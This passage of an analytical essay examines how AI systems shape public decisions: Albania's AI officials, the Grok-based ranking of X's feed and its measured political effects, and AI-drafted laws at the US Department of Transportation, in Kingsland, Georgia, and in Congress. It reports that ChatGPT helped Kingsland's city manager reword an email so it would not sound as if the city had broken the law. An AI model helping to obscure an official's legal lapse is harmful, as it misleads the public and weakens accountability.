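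If the government carries out its plan, the result will depend on the experts who sign off. One speech published by the Albanian Government attributes many shortcomings in procurement to a lack of expertise, not to corruption. The remedies it describes are training and moving procurement from the ministries to a single specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator. Both could raise *E* in the model. They might do more to keep decisions with people than the sign-off requirement, which guarantees only that someone has the right to refuse.

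Four steps would also give the AI system four chances to influence each tender. If it in effect decided each step with probability 0.20, as in the first example, and the steps were independent, it would decide at least one step in 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, of tenders. The figure would probably be lower in practice, because an expert who knows the ambulance market at one step is likely to know it at the next. But a fairly small influence on each step can still affect many contracts.

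This complicates the usual distinction between AI that assists and AI that decides. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pillay that governments should examine a system more closely the greater its impact and the more it decides autonomously. That is reasonable, but a system's autonomy depends partly on the official who approves its proposals. If an uninformed official always accepts them, the system may look like an assistant while in effect making the decisions.

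A list of AI office-holders would therefore be a poor guide to which AI systems hold power. It would include Diella and perhaps Ion, which Romania presented in 2023 as the world's first AI councillor. Ion was supposed to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live conversation with it was staged, and that its website had stopped responding by early 2025.

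The same list would leave out any AI system that drafts tenders or regulations in an ordinary office, as well as another Albanian project, 83 AI assistants that would each serve one member of parliament. The government expects them to be operating by the end of 2026, according to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault. They are meant to record sessions, brief members on proceedings they missed and suggest responses during debates. A member who missed a debate knows little about what was said in it, so *E* is low from the start. If members rely on these briefings, the assistants could affect how parliament votes without holding office.

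## Information flows: the algorithm that orders the feed on X

An AI system on the social network X, formerly Twitter, shapes what millions of people read about politics. The app's default feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow, in an order the system chooses for each user. In 2023, the alternative feed, Following, showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Nobody can read everything on X, so the system that orders posts has agenda control over what users hear about.

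### How X builds the feed

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company first published part of its ranking code in 2023. A new version followed in January 2026, when Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). Musk also said that the ranking had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported. X (2026) describes the process in the notes to its May 2026 release:

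1. Gather candidates. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches all of X for posts by strangers. It represents the user's past activity as a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts that match the user best.
2. Remove unsuitable posts. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything that comes from a blocked account or contains a muted word.
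3. Predict reactions. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply, repost it, follow its author, mark it "not interested", report it, and so on.
4. Calculate a score. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. Adjust and select. The system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. A last filter takes out spam, gore and deleted posts.

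In symbols, the score in step 4 is the sum of *wᵢ* × *P*(action *i*), where *wᵢ* is the weight for action *i*. Actions that X wants more of have positive weights, and actions such as blocking and reporting have negative ones.

Grok, a family of AI models from Musk's company xAI, has two roles in ordering the feed. The model in step 3 uses code that X adapted from Grok-1, an early version. It predicts a user's next action from what that user has liked, shared and answered before, whereas a chatbot predicts the next word in a text. X also runs a separate service that sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and broken rules. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, who studies each release of the code with the help of the AI model Claude, describes a Grok-based check that labels posts that fish for replies. Mick reports that, according to the code's own description, predicted replies then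 stop counting towards such a post's score, but that outsiders cannot confirm this is in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

The model predicts reactions to each post without regard to the other posts that could appear in the feed. X designed it this way to keep scores consistent and reusable. As a result, if all ten posts about a war took the same side, the prediction step would not detect it. The later adjustment limits how often the same author appears, but it does not limit repetition of the same opinion.

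### What people choose and what the model chooses

X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That describes how the model arrives at its predictions. People still decide which reactions count and how much each is worth. In August 2026 X published those weights too, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. Mick lists these among the weights in a release from shortly after 24 November:

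| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Liking the post | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.274 |
| Bookmarking the post | 0 |
| Marking it "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The negative weights look enormous because they apply to things people rarely do. A 0.1% chance that a user will report a post takes 0.234 off its score, which cancels a 33% chance of a like.

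A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. A like is worth 1, a reply is worth 10, and "not interested" starts at −10. Someone at the company then changes that last weight to −40.

| Post | *P*(like) | *P*(reply) | *P*(not interested) | Score at −10 | Score at −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about a politician | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
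| News report | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Before the change, the angry post ranks first and the photo ranks last. The change reverses the order, although the model's predictions stay the same.

Retraining the model can also change the order, even if the scoring weights stay the same. Suppose X retrains it on newer data, and the predicted chance of "not interested" for the angry post falls from 0.03 to 0.01. With the weight still at −40, that post scores 0.70 and returns to the top. Nobody at X chose that outcome, and anyone who watched only the weights would miss it.

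The real weight for "not interested" has also changed. Mick gives it as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, which looks more like people adjusting the weight by hand than a model fitting it to data, though the numbers alone are not enough to be sure.

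People also make exceptions. In July 2026, X changed the code to give priority to posts from mutual followers, users who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). According to Mick, the system may also try out new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers at around the 16th place in the feed.

### Experiments on the feed and political attitudes

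The best evidence that X's ranking affects what people think comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, of whom 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The study therefore tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

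The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
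| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. This is a small change for one person, but it took only seven weeks, and a platform can apply the same ranking to everyone who uses it.

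The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues may shift more easily than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

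Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, to see what the algorithm promoted. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts in the algorithmic feed had also drawn more reactions, with an average of 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

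Switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects, an asymmetry that Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) was their most striking finding. The researchers think the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. Those accounts stay in a user's chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched.

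The explanation fits the data, but the two groups also differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the algorithmic default. They may react differently to the same posts for reasons the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this properly. The experiment predates the Grok-based ranking by more than two years, so its figures do not measure the current feed's effects.

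An experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, reordered posts more selectively. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, about 1,250 people used X for ten days with a browser extension that changed the order of their For You feed. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. So changing the ranking can affect feelings between parties, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from swapping one whole feed for another.

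Earlier evidence had suggested otherwise. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported, also in *Science*, on an experiment conducted with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, more than 20,000 users of each platform saw either a chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one. The chronological group spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

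Differences between the treatments explain much of the disagreement. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it and found no detectable effect on their attitudes, and switching it off on X had none either. If the algorithm influences attitudes by changing whom people follow, switching it off would not have removed that influence. Studies in which people leave a platform altogether, and so also lose the accounts they follow, support this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

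A chronological feed also changes many things at once. Facebook users in the Meta study saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of these changes could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of only one kind of post and measured the feeling it was most likely to affect. Differences between the platforms, their owners and the years probably matter too, but no one has yet separated their effects by switching on an algorithm for Facebook or Instagram users who had never had one.

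### The model or its owner

Musk seems to be in charge of X's ranking. He announced two changes to it in October 2026, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X was developing models to better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). An owner who can redefine what counts as a good post holds the position that sets the feed's goals. This supports the view that AI's owners gain the power, not the AI.

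In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E*, the probability that the superior is informed about the options, is practically zero for any single feed, because nobody at X studies one user's candidate posts before the model ranks them. X's managers control feeds collectively, without reviewing each one. It matters to society whether they also know how a new ranking weight will affect, for example, how much war reporting people see.

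Several episodes suggest that the people who run X often discover the algorithm's faults after it is in use. In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have been spreading posts from accounts that users did not follow (MediaPost, 2026). In January Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and said it needed "massive improvements" (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

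The owner's intention may also explain less of the conservative tilt than it seems to. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. Right-wing posts may have drawn more reactions, so that an algorithm promoting posts with more reactions spread them without anyone intending it. Gauthier and colleagues nevertheless expect a feed's effects to depend on its owner's preferences. Both could be true, since an owner who likes an unintended tilt has no reason to remove it.

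Users may not want the result either. A Stanford-led study found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The title of a related paper, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), attributes the problem to engagement itself. People reply to posts that annoy them, and a model trained on those replies will predict more replies to similar posts. If the algorithm weights replies heavily, users get an angrier feed than they would have chosen.

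The owner therefore sets the objective, and the model in effect determines everything the objective leaves open, including how much news people see. By Chin and colleagues' test, the owner controls the feed only to the extent that someone at X measures such effects and would change the weights in response.

### What each party can reverse

Users can change their own feeds quite easily by muting words, blocking accounts and marking posts "not interested", a reaction the algorithm weights heavily. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the similarly high weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula because it lets people improve their feeds with a little effort, though the institute would have preferred clearer controls. Users can also install software that reorders posts on their own computers, as the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did without X's cooperation.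 But switching to the chronological feed doesn't remove accounts they followed because of the algorithm. They would have to unfollow those accounts themselves, and people who now agree with them have little reason to.

X has invited the public to submit changes to the code that ranks everyone's feed. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told TechCrunch that X's engineers would consider these submissions and that people can run parts of the system outside the company. X also offers a tool that shows frequent posters which labels its systems have put on their accounts and posts. X still decides which proposals to accept, and running a copy of the ranker outside the company doesn't change what anyone else sees.

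The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The experiments suggest that this option does less than it appears to, because switching the algorithm off did not change participants' opinions. A rule making the chronological feed the default for new users might achieve more. About three-quarters of the participants in the *Nature* study were already on the algorithmic feed when the study began, and the measurable effect occurred when people first moved to that feed. With a chronological default, more new users might choose whom to follow before the algorithm made suggestions, but nobody has tested this.

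A regulator would also have to know what X is actually running. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January 2026 code was a "redacted" version that gave only a pretence of transparency. The August release addressed part of this criticism by including the weights. In July Musk had promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that the live system matches it, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026). Without such a check, outsiders must rely on X's claim that the public code is what it runs. The code is also hard to review. The release that Mick analysed changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines, and Mick relied on an AI model to get through them. People who want to oversee X's algorithm may therefore have to trust a second AI system to interpret the code.

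The owner can reverse the most. X could change a weight in its next release or give everyone a chronological feed. A chronological feed would lose X some of its users' attention, since switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations in the *Nature* study. X earns part of its revenue from advertising, so it has a strong reason to keep that attention. Smaller corrections would lose less of it. According to Mick, X has already written code that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70% if they draw unusually many reposts or link clicks, a pattern the company calls "negativity", but the code was switched off in the release Mick read.

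## Rules: AI-drafted laws and regulations

Some American officials now use AI systems to draft laws and regulations, which are the next position up on Meadows's list. Making a rule means choosing the policy, drafting the text, checking it and enacting it. People still enact the rules, but choosing the policy is hard to separate from drafting the text. Whoever drafts a rule that data centres must be at least 500 feet from homes, rather than 300, is choosing a policy, even if nobody asked for a decision about distance.

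### A plan for federal safety rules

The US Department of Transportation writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's AI model Gemini could draft such rules. ProPublica, which revealed the plan in January 2026, reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work and the staff to do the rest. One employee took this to mean that their job would be proofreading.

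The department wanted to write regulations faster. Complex ones can take months or years, but Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. Zerzan said the rules didn't have to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough."

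At the December demonstration, the presenter typed in keywords for a topic an audience member had suggested. Gemini returned something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public document in which an agency proposes a rule and explains why. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

The department also has fewer people to check drafts, with a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At 20 minutes per draft, one employee could generate 24 in an eight-hour day, far more than anyone could check properly. Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency should generate no more AI text than its staff have time to review. Zerzan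 seems to have wanted the opposite, as he told the meeting that the department was "flooding the zone".

These figures are all ambitions or recollections of a sales pitch, not measurements. By January the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not published it, according to an employee briefed on the rule. It is unclear whether the department has published any Gemini-drafted rule since. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, which one of them called mostly marketing.

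The department also uses AI agents later in the process, to sort the public's comments on proposed rules and detect whether they are favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg story of August 2026. Public comment is a balancing loop, because objections can lead an agency to correct a bad proposal. If AI writes the proposal and also summarises the objections, officials could rely on AI for both sides of the argument. Ascher points out that it may be impossible to check such a summary without reading all the comments again.

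### Ordinances in Kingsland, Georgia

The most detailed evidence about AI-drafted law comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, released the full history of a free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh describes the sessions in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

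On 23 December 2025, after hearing talk of a possible data centre, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including the preamble, the noise limits, the water standards and the rules on testing generators. Before the city council voted on it in March 2026, one member praised it as "really good work", without knowing who had written it. The council passed it 3–0.

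The ordinance required large data centres to get a special permit, stand 500 feet from residential zones (300 in some cases) and use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). But it confined them to light and "heavy industrial" zones, and Kingsland has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). It also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement.

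Kingsland had also passed the ordinance without a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April Spell learned of the missing hearing while meeting a representative of a local river-protection group. Later that day, while working on an email to the representative, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword something so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

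Spell then apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and recommended a moratorium on data centres (The Current, *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote*, 2026). The businessman withdrew the request, and the council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

Few people watch Kingsland's duller rules so closely. One is an ordinance on backflow, which is when dirty water runs back into the public supply. While Spell was working on it, ChatGPT offered to turn the draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. The water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge,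 and did not recognise another fee.

In the data centre case, Spell chose the subject and the example to copy, but with the water fees, ChatGPT suggested writing them in the first place. Spell agreed to a fee resolution and the council approved it, but apparently nobody considered whether the charge should be annual or one-time.

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) contrasts this with sessions as short as three minutes. An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Someone could have read the policy carefully in those four days and found nothing wrong, so the lack of edits doesn't prove poor checking. The water fee is better evidence,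 since the superintendent spotted the mistake only after the city had adopted the fee.

One unusually open official is not enough to show how common this is, but Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions. Small cities such as Kingsland may be especially prone to this because they have few specialists. Spell, for example, often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer.

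### Congress's own drafters

The U.S. House Office of Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups now send it bills drafted with ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A person who has advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). This is one anonymous person's judgement, and the office does not seem to have published any timings.

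The office's workload is on firmer ground. Stan gives these figures from testimony in March 2026 by Warren Burke, who heads it:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Bills prepared in 2023–2024 | 30,494, of which members introduced far fewer (10,564 bills in all) |
| Amendments prepared | 21,484, up 46% since 2015–2016 |
| Attorneys in 2025 | 78, up 59% since 2019–2020 |
| Attorneys' average experience | Down 22% since 2019–2020 |
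| Attorneys with less than ten years' service | 58% |

If today's 78 attorneys had to do all of that work, each would prepare about 390 bills and 275 amendments in two years. Requests to the office in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying*. AI may explain part of the increase, but nobody has worked out how much. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) discusses the AI drafts in the context of a much longer erosion of Congress's institutions.

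These attorneys know how a bill should read, and they rewrite drafts that fall short, so an AI system that writes the first draft has little effective authority over the final wording. A staffer who asks Claude for a bill saves an afternoon, but an attorney then spends longer than that repairing it. Ascher advises federal agencies not to use AI where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. If Politico's source is right, many of the House's AI drafts take at least that much effort to check.

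Sometimes no one catches AI text before it enters the public record. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally pasted advice from Claude into the record along with language for the annual defence bill.

The four jobs fell to different people and systems in each case:

| | Transport rules (as planned) | Kingsland's data centre ordinance | Bills in the House |
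|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the policy** | Department officials, within the law | Spell chose the subject and the text to copy, and ChatGPT settled some of the details | Members, their staff and outside groups |
| **Drafting** | Gemini, with staff doing 10–20% | Mostly ChatGPT | Sometimes ChatGPT or Claude, then the office's attorneys |
| **Checking** | Remaining staff, then the White House | Spell, who says people review every ordinance | The office's attorneys |
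| **Enacting** | The department | The council | Congress and the president |

### What a drafter can get passed

People make the final decision in every case, so a drafter's power depends on what those people will accept. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 with a model of an agenda setter, someone who alone decides which proposal goes to a vote.

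In a simple example, possible policies run from 0 (no limits on data centres) to 100 (a near-total ban). Current law is at 20, the deciding voter wants 50, and the drafter wants 90. The rules bar amendments, so the voter must choose between the draft and current law.

The voter prefers whichever is closer to 50. Current law is 30 points away, so the voter will reject a draft at 90, which is 40 points away. A draft at 80 is as far away as current law, so it passes if the voter accepts a tie. Otherwise, the drafter can propose 79. The drafter gets nearly everything it wanted, even though the voter wanted something quite different and was free to reject the draft.

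If anyone can propose amendments, the result is 50, because another member can move to replace 80 with 50, and the deciding voter will support 50 over any alternative.

More generally, let the voter want *v* and let current law be *q*, somewhere below *v*. The voter accepts anything from *q* to 2*v* − *q*, so a drafter who wants more than *v* gets either what it wants or 2*v* − *q*, whichever is lower. The worse the voter finds current law, the more the drafter can get:

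| Current law | Result without amendments | Result with free amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kingsland's case was close to the first row, because the city had no standards for data centres when Spell asked for some. A council that fears an unregulated data centre will accept almost any draft. A drafter has less power when the existing law works tolerably well, because members can vote no without losing much. AI drafting may therefore have the most influence on new subjects, including AI itself.

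In the model, amendments are either barred or effortless, but in practice they take work. Suppose the voter dislikes working out an amendment as much as a policy 10 points from the one they want. With current law at 20, the voter will then accept any draft between 40 and 60, and the drafter gets 60. If the work is as bad for the voter as a policy 30 or more points away, the drafter gets 80, just as if the rules barred amendments. Part-time councillors who receive a long technical ordinance shortly before a vote may be in roughly that position.

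AI can also make amendments easier to draft. A councillor who dislikes a noise limit can get a replacement clause from a chatbot in seconds. But the councillor must first notice the limit and have a view on what it should be, and fast drafting doesn't save much of that work. Aghion and Tirole's model covers this problem of who knows enough to object, while Romer and Rosenthal's covers who gets to propose.

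### A drafter with defaults and no aim

Romer and Rosenthal's drafter wants a particular outcome, knows what the voter will accept and pushes the result as far toward that outcome as it can. A lobbyist who writes a bill for a friendly legislator fits that description quite well. ChatGPT probably had no goal for generator testing in Kingsland. Its text came from DeKalb's proposal, Spell's prompts and patterns in its training data. Ascher notes that past writing about a policy problem may shape what a model produces.

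An AI drafter of this kind has defaults, the choices it makes when nobody specifies anything, and they could fall anywhere. With current law at 20, the voter would accept a draft at 35 as readily as one at 65. A determined lobbyist could get 80, which is further from the voter's preferred 50 than either draft, so on this measure a council might do better with a chatbot than with an interest group. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) notes that legislators often adopt lobbyists' bills with few changes. Coglianese, who also commented on Albania's plans for Diella, told NPR that AI could reduce human mistakes and prejudices in lawmaking.

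The person who writes the prompt has aims, however. Ascher observes that language models generally follow users' instructions and tend to produce answers that users want to hear. If so, Spell was often the agenda setter in Kingsland. A clause that lets the city manager waive a rule gives more power to the official who ordered the draft, whoever thought of the clause. At the Department of Transportation, using Gemini could likewise shift power from experienced rule writers, who might object to a weak proposal, to the leaders who decide what to ask for. Humans would keep control in both cases, but fewer of them would share it.

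That explanation works less well for details the user never considered. Nothing suggests that Spell wanted residents to pay $25 every year instead of once. If no one wanted the annual fee, it doesn't show anyone's power, yet it became city policy. This fits Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

The model also assumes that the voter knows where the draft lies on the line. Kingsland's council could not have known how the ordinance would affect sites in a heavy industrial zone, because no such zone existed. A mistake like this doesn't make the draft too strict or too lenient, and a voter who compares the draft with current law may never notice it.

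Defaults could matter more when many governments use the same few chatbots. If a thousand towns ask one chatbot to draft a data centre ordinance and keep the noise limit it suggests, they will have roughly the same noise standard without anyone having debated it. The company that trains the chatbot could then unintentionally change the standard for the next thousand towns. Interest groups have long circulated model bills, but those bills have authors whom opponents can identify and argue with.

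Ascher suggests asking a model the same question several times, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty. If five drafts of the water ordinance contained five different fees, Spell would have had good reason to call the superintendent. Ascher also thinks matching answers deserve more confidence. But agreement is less reassuring when the concern is a model's default, because a model that always suggests an annual fee will give the same wrong answer five times.

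Kingsland might have copied DeKalb's rules without AI. Small governments borrow from larger ones, and an official with a word processor could also have left in a zone that the city doesn't have. But Ascher quotes the administrative law professor Bridget Dooling as saying that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official who retypes or edits an ordinance has to read at least some of it.

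### Legal limits

No regulation in the United States limited the use of AI to write laws or required a human to draft them, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, published in April 2026. Officials who rely on AI can still break other rules.

Federal agencies face the greatest legal risk when they draft with AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to use reasoned decision-making when they write rules, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, added that people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Agencies must also respond to significant public comments. If an AI summary of the comments leaves out an important objection and the agency never answers it, a court could strike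 down the rule.

This gives agencies a strong reason to keep capable people involved, but it may not guarantee that those people make the decisions. Courts look largely at the reasons an agency gives, and language models are good at producing fluent reasons. The presenter at the Department of Transportation reportedly said that most of what goes into the preambles of its rules is "word salad" that Gemini could write. If judges see only a polished preamble, they may not be able to tell whether officials weighed the reasons in it or merely approved them. Someone must also have the money and motive to sue, and lawsuits usually come after the agency has adopted the rule.

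The Act does not apply to Congress or to a city council. In Kingsland the problem was a missed hearing, which would have been just as serious if a lawyer had written the whole ordinance. Hearing requirements have an advantage over rules about AI because nobody has to prove who wrote the text. A hearing gives residents a chance to object before the vote, and in Kingsland at least one local group was clearly paying attention.

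### Political resistance

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026. It would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made that way. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses and then the approval of voters.

Krell told NPR that the proposed amendment would not ban AI drafting outright, and that lawmakers could still use AI for research and analysis. This fits the difference between drafting a law and choosing a policy, but it makes the amendment hard to apply. Krell did not explain who would determine that AI had replaced a human decision, or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a law must be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

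Kingsland's ordinances show how difficult that would be. A person asked for the data centre rules and elected people voted for them, so a court could find that humans made every decision. It could also find that ChatGPT decided the generator rules, because nobody else considered them. To choose, the court would need to know what Spell and the council had thought about, so the chat logs would be essential evidence. Hsieh's experience suggests that most governments would not readily hand them over. An amendment to the part of the constitution on the state legislature also might not apply to city councils.

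Calo also worries that lawmakers who rely on AI will never learn to write laws. In Sahoo's model, skill is lost when experienced people leave or fall out of practice, but new legislators might never have had the skill, and would have no earlier standard to compare their work with. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, where most attorneys have served less than ten years, may soon be training people who have mainly repaired AI drafts.

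Officials' use of AI has met resistance elsewhere too. In September 2026, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, accused colleagues of relying on AI to draft major county policy and called for rules (DiRienzo, 2026, *Should officials use AI to write laws?*). The following month, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew a public backlash for citing Gemini to support a position on who should attend cabinet meetings. Both disputes began because people knew or suspected that officials had used AI, whereas Kingsland's council did not know and so could not object.

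Disclosure would help with that, but the review that follows matters more. The AI Governance Institute recommends that organisations approve an AI draft only after a human reviewer has recorded at least one edit, comment or sign-off. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy could have met that standard, because someone had edited the contact details. Ascher proposes more demanding rules, under which reviewers would get the prompts as well as the output, have enough time to read both, and send a draft to more senior staff when a mistake in it could hurt people.

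## Self-organisation: groups of AI agents that form their own conventions

ChatGPT wrote much of Kingsland's data centre ordinance, but people had designed the council that passed it. The next position on Meadows's list is self-organisation, the power to change structures such as councils. AI agents would have this power if they could set up or reorganise an institution in ways nobody had planned.

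### What counts as self-organisation

Meadows described self-organisation as "creating whole new structures and behaviors" (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly). The rules for self-organisation determine what a system can add to itself or remove, and under what conditions. To count as self-organising by this description, a group of AI agents must produce a role, norm or procedure that nobody designed for them, and be able to change it later.

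Many groups of agents fail this test. If a software company tells one agent to plan, ten to write code and one to check their work, the company has designed the structure. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) describes coding tools in which a main program breaks a job into steps and sends each step to another program, which may divide it again. He calls this a way of managing prompts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues also distinguish fixed roles and workflows from coordination that emerges as agents interact.

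Some groups are harder to classify as self-organised. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually developed specialised roles, but researchers wrote the rules of the market.

A group of agents could pass the test without having any power over people, just as a chess club can organise itself by inventing its own rules without governing anyone else. Human control is at risk only if the group's structure lasts, binds people outside the group and is hard for them to dissolve.

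### The naming game

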